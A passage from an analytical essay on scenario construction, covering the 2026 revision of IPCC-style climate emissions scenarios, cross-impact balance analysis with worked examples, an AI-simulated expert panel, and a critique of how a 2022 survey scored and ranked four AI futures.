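The new set has seven scenarios, which ScenarioMIP named after their emissions levels. In High, governments roll back climate policy and clean technology stalls. In Medium, the policies in force in 2025 continue. Hausfather calculates that the top of the warming range in 2100 falls from 4.7°C in SSP5-8.5 (4.6°C in his comparison of scenario generations) to 3.3°C in High. Total CO2 emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about 3,820 billion tonnes in High, half the roughly 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5.

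In their 2026 paper, Van Vuuren and colleagues give three reasons for calling emissions in the old highest case implausible: the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. The SRES team warned in 2000 against judging plausibility only by extending current trends. The 2026 paper relies on trends much more heavily, though it also describes how they might reverse. For example, shortages of materials could stop solar, wind and batteries from getting cheaper, and local opposition could block wind farms.

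Van Vuuren and colleagues take a position between Schneider's and that of his opponents. They give no probabilities, arguing that these require subjective judgments that many researchers do not share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible" likelihood, while openly calling plausibility a subjective judgment, and they expect people to consider High less likely than the scenarios in the middle. Calling SSP5-8.5 implausible therefore means that its probability is below some unspecified threshold.

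Earlier generations of scenarios used a world without climate policy as a baseline, while the new set starts from current policy and includes cases where governments strengthen, keep or weaken it. Some of the drop in the highest-emissions case therefore comes from the change of baseline rather than from progress in cutting emissions.

Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, about 1.7°C less than RCP8.5, the old top scenario. Hausfather and colleagues tried to separate the effect of policy and better technology from the effect of RCP8.5 being at the high end of the baselines. They compared current policies with the average baseline in an IPCC database, which leads to about 3.5°C. The difference of 0.7°C is the effect of policy and better technology, and the remaining 1.0°C reflects how extreme RCP8.5 was.

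The 0.7°C figure depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Progress would be almost zero measured against the lowest baselines, whose emissions were close to those expected under current policies, and 1.7°C measured against RCP8.5. The average baseline is a more reasonable comparison than either extreme, but it reflects the scenarios modellers chose to publish, which are not a random sample of possible futures. It has some outside support, since the International Energy Agency and the research project Climate Action Tracker estimated baseline warming at 3.5°C and 3.6°C before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Hausfather and colleagues also think the database slightly understates where emissions were heading in 2011, because many of its scenarios already included some later falls in the cost of clean energy.

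### Was the old case ever plausible?

Chris Smith, a co-author of the 2026 paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 but that the world had since made it implausible. King, another co-author, also credits climate action in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026). Their best evidence is that people in 2010 had seen global emissions rise by 30% and coal use by nearly 50% over the previous decade, while clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s.

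Critics of RCP 8.5 object to its assumptions about coal. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that a fivefold increase in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. Liebreich goes further in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, arguing that no one familiar with the scenario's assumptions could honestly have called it plausible after 2006, when China set a target of cutting energy use per unit of GDP by 20% within five years.

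Coal reserves are stronger evidence against RCP8.5 than China's target is. Global emissions stayed close to RCP8.5 for several years after China set its target, so the target alone did not show that the scenario was impossible. The reserves argument also has limits. Reserves are known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, and prices and technology can change. The new High scenario also uses considerably more fossil fuel than total reserves. Van Vuuren and colleagues still call it plausible because it stays well below estimates of total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract today.

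Hausfather and colleagues take the middle view that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, even in 2011, but that a doubling was possible. This seems the best reading of the evidence because it fits the rapid growth of the 2000s without assuming that such growth would last another 90 years, and it allows for real progress since then.

Some researchers defend simulating very high emissions, even if they are unlikely, because some risks appear only at high levels of warming. Warming could also release more CO2 and methane, so lower human emissions might still produce a very hot world. These are good reasons to study an extreme case, but not to treat it as the expected one.

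### Similar emissions, different worlds

When designing the High scenario, the modellers found that two very different worlds could produce similar emissions. In SSP5, economies grow fast, technology advances quickly and international institutions are strong. In SSP3, nationalism returns, regional conflicts spread, countries put up trade barriers and climate policy collapses. Parson and colleagues had described the same pattern in the SRES scenarios.

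The SSP5 versions often had slightly higher emissions, so a ranking by emissions alone would usually have put SSP5 on top. Van Vuuren and colleagues instead chose SSP3 to represent the worst case because its "high challenges to adaptation" made it more interesting for studying the effects of climate change. A flood or a failed harvest does more damage where people are poor and their neighbours will not trade with them.

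Choosing a nationalist world for the High scenario has little effect on the temperatures that climate models produce, because the models' inputs are emissions and land use. The choice matters more to researchers who study harm, since it determines what kind of society faces those temperatures. They can still pair the results from High with a richer and more cooperative world, where the same warming would probably do less damage.

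The choice was fairly easy because SSP3 was clearly worse on vulnerability and only slightly better on emissions. The previous generation of scenarios was harder to rank. SSP5-8.5 reached 4.7°C of warming in a rich world, while SSP3-7.0 reached 3.7°C in a divided one. Ranking those two by harm requires estimating how much damage an extra degree does and how much of that damage wealth and cooperation can prevent.

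Neither the old set nor the new one includes such an estimate. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked modellers to leave out the effects of climate change on farming, economic growth and the rest of society, because other researchers will add them later and would otherwise count them twice. The High scenario therefore includes more than 3°C of warming but none of its effects on society. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their judgment of plausibility depends on this assumption, especially for the hottest scenarios.

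### The bottom of the range and the years after 2100

The lowest scenarios now project more warming. SSP1-1.9, the most optimistic of the previous set, reached 1.5°C in 2100, and its replacement, Very Low, reaches 1.6°C. The gap is larger around mid-century, when warming in Very Low peaks at about 1.8°C before falling. SSP1-1.9 assumed emissions would fall rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. Very Low therefore adds about 310 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 110 billion in the older scenario. Every scenario in the new set passes 1.5°C.

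Trends since 2015 have ruled out futures at both ends of the range, and the gap in warming between the lowest and highest scenarios in 2100 has narrowed from 3.2°C to 1.7°C. This is worse news for someone who measures danger by the chance of passing 1.5°C than for someone most worried about 4°C or more.

Warming of 4°C is still possible. Each scenario has a range of possible warming because scientists are unsure how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases. Under the High scenario, warming has a 5% chance of exceeding 4.4°C by 2100. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* points out that warming under High also continues after 2100 and reaches the old scenario's 2100 level around 2150. The IPCC has also raised its assessment of the harm done at any given temperature, so the worst-case harm has probably fallen by less than the worst-case temperature.

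The ranking of the scenarios below the highest also depends on the time horizon. High-to-Low follows the same emissions as High until mid-century, then cuts them to net zero by 2100. It passes 2°C in the 2040s, and Medium passes it around 2050. By 2100, however, Medium is slightly hotter, at 2.9°C against 2.8°C, and still warming. High-to-Low is therefore the greater concern for a bridge designed to last until 2060, while Medium is the greater concern for sea level in 2200. The order in 2100 itself means little, because the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

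### What real emissions can and cannot test

Researchers can test the early years of a scenario against emissions records. Over the past decade, global emissions have followed RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5, so RCP8.5 describes that period poorly. Researchers can also use the records to test specific assumptions, such as continued rapid growth in coal use. Nobody can yet test most scenarios of AI catastrophe in this way.

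If RCP8.5 does not happen, that cannot show how likely it was in 2011. Suppose one expert had given it a 10% chance and another a 1% chance. The first would have given a 90% chance that it would not happen and the second 99%, so the outcome would favour the second expert by a factor of only 1.1. Judging the experts properly would require the outcomes of many such forecasts, and this century will provide only one.

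RCP8.5 also assumed no climate policy, but governments did adopt some. Emissions may have stayed below its projections because the scenario was always unrealistic or because that assumption no longer held. If governments acted partly because of frightening projections, the scenario helped prevent the emissions it described.

The decision to retire it is not an independent test either. Pielke points out in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, a critical account of who designs these scenarios, that many of the researchers behind the 2026 set have been central to the work for two decades or more. ScenarioMIP did consult widely, with an advisory group of more than 80 people and several rounds of review. But neither outside reviewers nor the designers can observe what would have happened under different policies, and the High scenario will be just as hard to judge. If governments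 keep their climate policies, emissions will probably stay below it, and nobody will learn what a rollback would have done.

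## Cross-impact analysis: scoring the IPCC's storylines for consistency

When the IPCC published its SRES scenarios in 2000, researchers could check whether the assumptions within each scenario were consistent, even though it was too early to compare the scenarios with the century's actual emissions. A scenario with good schools, high incomes and a small population is consistent, because education tends to raise incomes and lower birth rates. If the schools are bad, the scenario needs another explanation for the high incomes.

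Cross-impact analysis turns judgments like these into numbers. Researchers used one version of it to rate the SRES storylines, and futures that relied heavily on fossil fuels got very high scores. Climate researchers now consider the highest-emissions scenarios implausible, which raises the question of what those scores measured.

### Events that change one another's chances

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer invented cross-impact analysis in 1966 for a card game called Future. Each event in the game had a probability, players rolled a special die to determine whether it happened, and events already played changed the chances of later ones. Programmers at the University of California, Los Angeles put the game on a computer in 1968, the year Gordon and Hayward published their first experiments with the method.

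Experts first give each event an initial probability. They then fill in a matrix with a row and a column for every event, recording how strongly each row event would raise or lower the probability of each column event. A computer picks an event at random and makes a random draw to decide whether it happens. If it happens, the computer adjusts the probabilities of the undecided events. The computer then picks another event, and the run ends when every event is settled. After many runs, the share in which an event happened becomes its revised probability.

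Gordon and Hayward needed a rule for the adjustment. Leaving out a term for timing, it was:

new P = P ± S × P × (1 − P)

S is the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1. A helpful influence of strength 0.5 raises an event's probability from 40% to 52%. The shift shrinks as P approaches 0 or 1, so the probability always stays within that range. The experts supplied only the strength. The analysts chose the formula, and a different one would have given different probabilities from the same answers.

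Later versions asked experts for the conditional probabilities directly. Those answers must satisfy a coherence condition:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

P(A|B) is the chance of A if B happens. The condition holds because B either happens or doesn't, so the overall chance of A is a weighted average of its chances in the two cases.

Experts who answer one question at a time can easily give probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that global coal use doubles and a 40% chance that climate talks collapse. The expert also puts the chance of coal use doubling at 60% if the talks collapse and 20% if they don't. The last three answers imply a 36% chance that coal use doubles (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), not the 30% the expert first gave.

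An analyst could make the estimates consistent by raising the chance of coal doubling (A) to 36%, lowering the chance of a collapse (B) to 25%, or lowering the chance of coal doubling without a collapse to 10%. If another event has a 33% chance, coal doubling ranks above it after the first repair and below it after either of the others. In 1974, Duperrin and Godet made the repair systematic with SMIC, a French method that looks for a coherent set of probabilities close to the experts' answers, though someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

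The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of events. Gordon recommended using 10 to 40, and 40 events make 1,560 ordered pairs. Even a complete and coherent set of answers about pairs does not determine the probability of a whole scenario. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance, and knowing whether one happened doesn't change the probability of any other. The chance that all three happen can still be anything from 0% to 25%. The simulation gives a single figure only because its adjustment rule adds assumptions that the answers don't contain.

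### Replacing probabilities with scores

Intelligence analysts, who took up the method soon after its invention, often replaced the probabilities with plus and minus signs. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, published a more formal alternative, the cross-impact balance (CIB) method, in 2006. Experts score influences, and the method uses their scores to test whole scenarios.

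In *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) write that a typical analysis has 10 to 20 factors, each with two to four possible states. For every pair of factors, experts rate how much each state of one would promote or restrict each state of the other, on a scale from −3 (strongly restricting) to +3 (strongly promoting). A scenario consists of one state for each factor.

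To test a scenario, the software takes one factor at a time and adds up the scores that each of its possible states receives from the rest of the scenario. In symbols, if zᵢ is the chosen state of factor i, and C(zᵢ → l) is the influence of that state on state l of factor j, then:

total for state l of factor j = sum of C(zᵢ → l) over every factor i except j

The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state has the highest total or ties for it. This resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A scenario's score is the largest gap between a chosen state's total and the highest total for that factor, so a fully consistent scenario scores zero.

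### A matrix small enough to check by hand

The scores below are invented. Each number shows how strongly the condition on the left supports the state at the top. The opposite state (weak policy, slow progress or high coal use) gets the same number with its sign reversed.

| Condition | Strong climate policy | Fast progress in clean technology | Low coal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong policy | – | +2 | +2 |
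| Weak policy | – | −1 | −2 |
| Fast progress | +1 | – | +1 |
| Slow progress | −1 | – | −1 |
| Low coal use | +1 | +1 | – |
| High coal use | −2 | −1 | – |

The scenario with weak policy, slow progress and high coal use is consistent because each state scores higher than its alternative, given the other two. Slow progress and high coal use give strong policy a total of −3, so weak policy gets +3. Weak policy and high coal use give fast progress −2, so slow progress scores higher. Weak policy and slow progress give low coal use −3, so high coal use scores higher.

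Suppose a different expert thinks that weak policy helps clean technology, because light regulation leaves inventors free to experiment. This expert changes one score, the influence of weak policy on fast progress, from −1 to +2. The table gives the inconsistency scores of all eight scenarios before and after the change.

| Policy | Clean technology | Coal use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
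| Strong | Fast | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | Fast | High | 6 | 6 |
| Strong | Slow | Low | 6 | 6 |
| Strong | Slow | High | 6 | 6 |
| Weak | Fast | Low | 4 | 4 |
| Weak | Fast | High | 4 | 0 |
| Weak | Slow | Low | 6 | 6 |
| Weak | Slow | High | 0 | 2 |

The scenario with weak policy, slow progress and high coal use is no longer consistent, while a version with fast progress becomes consistent. If the expert had chosen +1 instead of +2, fast and slow progress would have tied, and both scenarios would have been consistent. A planner who keeps only consistent scenarios would drop what is probably the worst future in the set because of one expert's opinion about regulation. The clean scenario remains consistent either way because it does not include weak policy.

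### What the method found in the SRES storylines

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis to test the four main storylines in the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). The IPCC had presented the storylines as equally sound, but Schweizer and Kriegler found that they "vary widely in internal consistency". They also searched the possible combinations of assumptions for futures that the SRES team had missed, and concluded that the SRES scenarios underrepresented one kind of highly carbon-intensive development.

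Vanessa Schweizer had begun this work for her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In the *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she explains that some of the scenarios described trends that reinforce one another and could therefore last, while others described unstable conditions, more like a transitional stage. She inferred that the scenarios were not equally plausible as accounts of long-term trends.

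Schweizer also changed some of the judgments to see which results held. Highly carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions that might exceed anything in SRES, were perfectly consistent and stayed that way under most changes. A1T, the version of the rapid-growth storyline that relies on non-fossil energy, was more sensitive, and became much more consistent when she strengthened the assumed influence of global environmental policy on the energy system. How consistent A1T seems therefore depends heavily on how effective a reader expects climate policy to be.

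SRES originally had separate scenario groups for a world that turned to coal and one that turned to unconventional oil and gas. At a meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000, the delegates who approved the summary merged them into A1FI. This reduced the fossil-intensive groups from two of seven to one of six. A reader who gave each group equal weight would have lowered the chance of a fossil-intensive future from 29% to 17% without any new evidence about energy.

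### One and a half million combinations

In 2014, Schweizer and Brian O'Neill published a larger study intended to help design the SSP narratives. They wanted to know what makes it hard for a society to cut emissions (challenges to mitigation) and what makes it hard to cope with a changed climate (challenges to adaptation).

They invited 74 experts to choose the most important factors, and 25 replied in time. The replies produced 13 factors, including population, income, extreme poverty, carbon intensity and quality of governance. Each could follow a low, medium or high trend, which makes 1,594,323 (3¹³) combinations.

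The matrix needed 1,404 judgments, far more than one person could sensibly make, so Schweizer and O'Neill divided them among 19 experts by field. Each expert answered between 108 and 216 questions. Workshop participants answered 108 in an hour or less, roughly half a minute each, which is quick for questions such as how strongly poor governance encourages water scarcity worldwide over many decades.

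Software then scored every combination for inconsistency. The worst scored 93 or more, while the best 1,000 scored between 0 and 9. Schweizer and O'Neill kept those 1,000 and sorted them by how hard they would make mitigation and adaptation. They gave each trend a value from 1 (low challenge) to 3 (high challenge) and added the values with equal weights. The CIB scores and the challenge values are both ordinal, so this step has the same weakness as adding up Low, Mid and High in an AI risk table.

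In about 850 of the 1,000 combinations, mitigation and adaptation were similarly difficult, usually at a medium or high level. The other 150 or so were mixed, with one challenge much greater than the other. Schweizer and O'Neill acknowledged that different weights could produce more of these mixed combinations. They left the share of people living on coasts out of the totals. Including it moved combinations into the group where both challenges were high, which they considered an artefact because the factor had little connection with the others.

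The researchers had enough judgments to divide the experts into two panels and compare the results, which was one of the study's main strengths. Both panels linked poor governance to worlds that would struggle to adapt. In the first panel's results, strong innovation could make it easier to cut emissions while leaving many people poor and vulnerable, but the second panel's results did not show this pattern. The governance finding is therefore more secure, and it supports Van Vuuren and colleagues' 2026 decision to use a divided, badly governed world for their highest-emissions scenario.

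### Carbon-heavy futures after 2026

Some carbon-heavy futures that might have exceeded the highest SRES emissions received perfect CIB scores. These futures only partly match the ones now judged implausible after the 2026 revision, so the revision does not establish that the method gave high scores to futures that were never going to happen.

A1FI leads to about as much warming as SSP5-8.5, so a future well above A1FI would now look implausible. However, CIB uses broad states, such as high carbon intensity, that each cover a range of possible emissions. The 2026 revision rules out the top of the range, but its new High scenario, with weak policy and stalled technology, could fit many of the same states at much lower emissions.

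The stories differ more than the emissions do. SSP5-8.5 takes place in a fast-growing, inventive world. But when Schweizer and O'Neill looked for consistent futures where cutting emissions was hard and adapting was easy, they found ones in which most historical trends continued and weak innovation kept energy use and carbon intensity high. High population and good governance also appeared in this group, but they found no particular logic for either in their results. Their study therefore gave little support to the narrative later attached to the highest emissions.

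The reasons for the 2026 revision do not show that the assumptions of a coal-heavy world contradict one another. Abundant coal, weak policy and slow progress in clean technology could still reinforce each other in a world that had all three. The world moved in a different direction, partly because governments adopted policies of the kind Schweizer had found very important for A1T. Schweizer's use of CIB had correctly identified a judgment that mattered a great deal, but the method could not be used to determine which way that judgment should go.

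At the time, the evidence seemed to favour the carbon-heavy futures. Schweizer noted in her fellowship report that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, and she thought her results had anticipated this. Over the following decade, emissions fell below that path. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) blamed "a failure of self-correction in science" for the continued use of outdated scenarios. Consistency scores could not have provided that correction, because a matrix of influences contains no measurements of coal use.

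### Consistency was never a probability

Defenders of CIB can reply that none of this counts against it, because the method was never meant to forecast. It leaves out probabilities by design. One strength that Weimer-Jehle and colleagues collected from earlier studies is that CIB finds futures that a group of experts relying on intuition would miss. For that purpose, a coal-heavy future is worth finding even if it has only a 2% chance.

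This is a good defence of the method, but some of its users have wanted more from it. Schweizer wrote that her research was ultimately meant to introduce judgments of likelihood, and she treated the consistency test as a first step. She also moved from "not equally consistent" to "not equally plausible", and many readers would take the second phrase as a statement about probability.

Even the three-factor matrix, with its original scores, shows that consistency differs from probability. The test starts from each of the eight scenarios in turn and switches every factor at once to its best-supported state, leaving tied factors unchanged. It repeats this step until the scenario settles or enters a loop. Three starting points lead to the coal-heavy scenario, two lead to the clean one, and the other three end up in a loop. Treating these counts as odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the coal-heavy future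 would assume that all eight starting points are equally likely, which nothing in the matrix supports.

An inconsistent future can also be very likely for a while. No consistent scenario from the original matrix combines fast progress in clean technology with high coal use. Yet in the mid-2020s, prices for solar panels and batteries fell rapidly while global coal use reached record highs. If a transition takes thirty years, a planner with a twenty-year horizon may need to worry most about a future that CIB excludes. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that removing inconsistent futures may narrow the discussion too much.

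Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, recommended CIB for the next round of climate scenarios but thought it would be more useful alongside techniques that ensure variety. He also warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix affect the results. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote him as saying that other foresight methods share this problem, but that in CIB it is "masked by the formalism". For example, anyone reading the final list of consistent scenarios would see that one future had disappeared, but not that this was because the expert thought light regulation helps inventors.

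The defence against this is to publish the matrix with the reasons for each score, so that critics can change an entry and run the analysis again. Wack's team at Shell could explain why they found a future implausible, but outsiders couldn't rerun their reasoning. CIB makes that possible, which seems a bigger advantage than the scores themselves. But because the matrix scores factors in pairs, it has trouble when a third factor changes how two others affect each other. A carbon tax, for instance, might speed up clean technology only where people trust the government to keep it.

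The method is still in use. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, applies it to a "polycrisis" model in which each factor is an entire global system, as its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes.

### Panels simulated by AI

CIB is hard to use well, largely because a careful study needs many hours from experts in different fields. Smaller projects therefore limit the number of factors. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, replaced the experts with a language model and applied the method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

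Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played all five experts, who had different specialities, such as policy, technology and public attitudes. The simulated experts had instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach one answer on each item. They settled on 15 factors with three states each, which makes about 14 million combinations. The panel gave every entry in the matrix a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5.

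Software then simulated 10,000 paths from 2025 to 2050, varying the scores at random. Low-confidence scores varied more than high-confidence ones, and the variation grew for later years. More paths reached the net-zero state as 2050 approached. Ross and Ross attribute this to the panel's judgments, under which stronger policy, more renewable energy and better grids increasingly support that outcome.

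A second simulated panel, with ten characters representing groups such as industry, households and unions, chose one path for energy models. It was told to favour paths that reached net zero by 2050 and could choose a high-emissions path only if it justified an exception. An earlier screening step had also removed paths with large sudden shifts that lacked a credible story. These rules are reasonable for choosing a goal, but they would work poorly for finding the worst outcome, since many disasters are large sudden shifts.

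Ross and Ross tested their results against random changes to the panel's own matrix, and they report no comparison with a human panel or with past events. The random changes show whether small errors in individual scores would matter. In one test, the changes were typically 0.3 points, a tenth of the 3-point change that removed the worst scenario from the three-factor example. Varying the scores according to the model's confidence allows larger changes, but mainly where that confidence was low, so a wrong score given with high confidence would hardly change.

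Using one model for all five experts makes this worse. Schweizer and O'Neill learned which of their findings to trust partly because two groups of people disagreed. Five experts simulated by the same model may disagree and still share the same errors, because their positions all come from the same training. Ross and Ross suggest using different AI models for the different experts, which should help, although models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

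Ross and Ross say the simulated panel can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. They also published more than 250,000 words of its discussions, so a critic can look up the reasoning behind any score. Researchers could test the panel directly by giving it Schweizer and O'Neill's 13 factors and comparing its 1,404 judgments with those of the 19 human experts. If the two matrices produced different lists of the 1,000 best futures, the researchers could trace the difference to particular entries and ask the experts about them.

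## A 2022 expert survey that ranked four AI futures

Four years before Ross and Ross simulated their panels, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey surveyed human experts about the future of AI. All three researchers worked at the National Intelligence University, which educates staff of the US intelligence agencies, and wrote in a personal capacity. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022) builds four scenarios from the survey answers, ranging from Balancing Act, the mildest, to Emergence, the worst. The paper gives impact and likelihood scores for every component of the scenarios, so readers can redo much of the arithmetic and see why Emergence ranked worst.

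### From survey answers to stories

Kilian and colleagues used morphological analysis, as the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations did for their AI scenarios. They used 14 factors, such as how suddenly AI improves, who develops it and how strong international governance is, and formed each future by choosing one condition for every factor. Four factors had four possible conditions and ten had three, which gives 15,116,544 possible futures (4⁴ × 3¹⁰). They count 47 conditions, though their table of scores lists 46.

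The survey asked how likely each condition was and how it would affect society and security if it happened. Kilian's *AI Alternative Futures* worksheet offered five answers to each question. The likelihood answers ranged from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". The impact answers ranged from greatly increasing security to greatly decreasing it, with "no effect" in the middle. The team received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

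The average answers became scores between 0 and 1, and a higher impact score meant more danger. A "fast takeoff", in which a human-level system turns itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, had the highest impact score (0.88), followed by an AI arms race (0.86). The United States or Western Europe developing advanced AI first had the highest likelihood score (0.78).

Kilian and colleagues then paired the conditions and averaged each pair's two impact scores and two likelihood scores. An algorithm sorted the resulting 1,120 pairs into groups with similar scores. The researchers chose to use four groups and wrote a story for each.

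| Future | World it describes | Arrival of advanced AI | Kilian and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Nations turn inward, AI improves slowly, and cyberattacks are the main danger | After about 2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Accelerating Change | Technology giants gain power at the expense of states | About 2042–2062 | One of the more plausible futures |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI systems interact and adapt across networks | About 2042–2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
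| Emergence | An arms race leads to a fast takeoff outside the West | Before 2042 | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

### A consistency check that may have removed nothing

Morphological analysis normally includes a step that discards contradictory futures. The analyst checks whether each pair of conditions from different factors can coexist. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives an example from Swedish planning for bomb shelters. A plan to build shelters only in the largest cities contradicts a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter, so the analyst drops every plan that contains both. Other pairs fail for practical reasons, such as a strategy of preventing the hazard itself when the hazard is an earthquake.

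A few hundred of these judgments are enough for a problem with 100,000 combinations. According to Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), the check can typically remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations. Kilian and colleagues' list contains some clear contradictions. For example, AI that stays about as capable as it was in 2022 cannot also go through a fast takeoff. Ruling out that pair alone would remove one future in sixteen, or about 945,000.

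Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs of conditions remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. But their 14 factors yield only 981 pairs from different factors, and adding a 47th condition would raise that only to about 1,024. They probably also included three speculative routes to superintelligence that their appendix defines separately, such as an internet that becomes intelligent by itself. Counting these as a fifteenth factor gives 1,119 pairs. If they did include them, they removed only pairs from within the same factor, such as fast takeoff with slow takeoff, and kept every contradiction between factors.

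Koessler and Schuett describe the study as an application of cross-impact analysis, but Kilian and colleagues never asked respondents how much one event would change the chances of another. They told respondents to judge each condition independently, then calculated correlations between the scores to look for connections. The highest was 0.994, between the main type of risk and the main technical safety problem. They suggest that such links show how a change in one condition could affect another, but correlated scores can't show this, because a pessimist who rates everything as dangerous and an optimist who rates everything as safe will produce a strong correlation between two conditions that have no effect on each other.

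### The likelihood of two things at once

Averaging the likelihoods of two events doesn't give the likelihood that both will happen, though it is a reasonable way to combine two people's estimates of the same event. Kilian and colleagues give an example that combines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as humans in every domain, with a competitive takeoff, in which companies and governments race to develop advanced AI over months or years. AGI has an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and the competitive takeoff has an impact of 0.50 and a likelihood of 0.55. Kilian and colleagues average the two likelihoods to get 0.53.

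But the combination cannot be more likely than AGI alone, so its probability is at most 0.51. For any two events A and B, the limits are:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, because the events must then overlap. Here it is 0.06. If AGI and a competitive takeoff were independent, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or 0.28. The actual chance could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51, depending on how much one makes the other more or less likely, and the survey included no question about that.

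The same error affects nearly every pair and can be much larger than 0.02. The average of two different numbers is always larger than the smaller one, so whenever two likelihoods differ, the rule exceeds the maximum possible joint likelihood by half the difference. Low capability (0.27) and first development in the West (0.78) average 0.525, almost twice the maximum of 0.27.

Averaging gets worse as a story gets longer. Each added condition can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged, but it raises the average if it scores above that average. People seem to make a similar mistake even when they aren't using a formula. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a psychology paper on probability judgments, gives weighted averaging as one explanation for the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman found among professional forecasters.

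### Likelihoods that add up to 1.51

One could defend the averages by arguing that the scores were never probabilities. The scores for when advanced AI will arrive support this. Respondents gave 0.42 to less than 20 years, 0.66 to 20 to 40 years and 0.43 to more than 40 years. These scores total 1.51, while probabilities for three separate periods cannot add up to more than 1.

The slight overlap between the survey's periods is unlikely to explain the total. The first period ends in 2040, the second runs from 2035 to 2070, and the third starts around 2062. For overlap to explain the total, respondents would have needed to see at least a 51% chance that advanced AI would arrive in 2035–2040 or 2062–2070. The regional scores add up to 1.59, even though only one region can be first.

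*Scenario Mapping*, one version of the survey, told participants to think "in terms of 'plausibility' more than probability". If the scores are read that way, they are ordinal. The most plausible period is 20 to 40 years, but the gap between 0.66 and 0.43 has no definite size, and averaging two scores does not measure how plausible the two conditions are together.

Another option is to rescale each factor's scores to add up to 1, which gives 28%, 44% and 28% for the three periods. These could be valid probabilities, but rescaling is a guess at how respondents would have divided a fixed total, and they might have changed some answers more than others.

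Kilian and colleagues sometimes treat the scores as probabilities anyway, describing the result for 20 to 40 years as "almost 70 percent probability". They also take the low likelihood of a fast takeoff, among other results, as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the standard arguments about AI risk. The fast takeoff score is weak evidence that researchers had changed their minds. It was 0.45, which becomes 24% when the scores for the four kinds of takeoff are rescaled to add up to 100%. An even split would give 25%, and the two joint favourites are only five points ahead.

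They also quote a forecast that follows the rules. In July 2022, the AI researcher Connor Leahy gave AGI a 20–30% chance of arriving within five years, 50% by 2030 and 99% by 2100. Those numbers are consistent with one another and can be checked against later events.

### How "Emergence" became the worst future

K-means, the algorithm that formed the groups, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Here each point was a pair of conditions, placed by its impact and likelihood. The algorithm therefore grouped pairs with similar scores, whether or not they could belong to the same future.

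For example, advanced AI that arrives within 20 years and comes from the West has an average impact of 0.49 and an average likelihood of 0.60. Advanced AI that takes more than 40 years to arrive and is dangerous mainly because of system failures has averages of 0.51 and 0.585. These two pairs of conditions have nearly the same averages, so k-means would probably group them together, even though they can't both occur in the same future.

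Kilian and colleagues then used the scores to assign conditions to the four futures. Emergence includes nine conditions, each with the highest impact score in its factor: AGI, a fast takeoff, control by a single lab or government programme, an arms race, arrival within 20 years, the current approach to AI, a compute overhang (a sudden gain from using existing hardware far more efficiently), development in Asia, and AI systems that seek power.

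Emergence was therefore the worst future by construction, because its rank reflected how respondents rated each of its elements separately. Nobody asked them whether a fast takeoff would be more dangerous during an arms race, or whether strong governance would make it safer. *AI Alternative Futures*, a call for participants in the survey, presents this as a strength of the design, since rating elements separately might reveal combinations that nobody had considered. Separate ratings may be useful for finding new futures, but they don't help to rank them.

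Readers can use the published scores to try other rules. The table compares Emergence with Accelerating Change on seven factors. Each cell gives the impact score, then the likelihood score.

| Factor | Accelerating Change | Emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Moderate (0.47, 0.62) | AGI (0.74, 0.51) |
| Takeoff | Competitive (0.50, 0.55) | Fast (0.88, 0.45) |
| Who has advanced AI | Several leading companies (0.56, 0.66) | One lab or programme (0.75, 0.38) |
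| Arrival | 20–40 years (0.59, 0.66) | Under 20 years (0.78, 0.42) |
| Competition | Corporate monopolies (0.71, 0.63) | Arms race (0.86, 0.67) |
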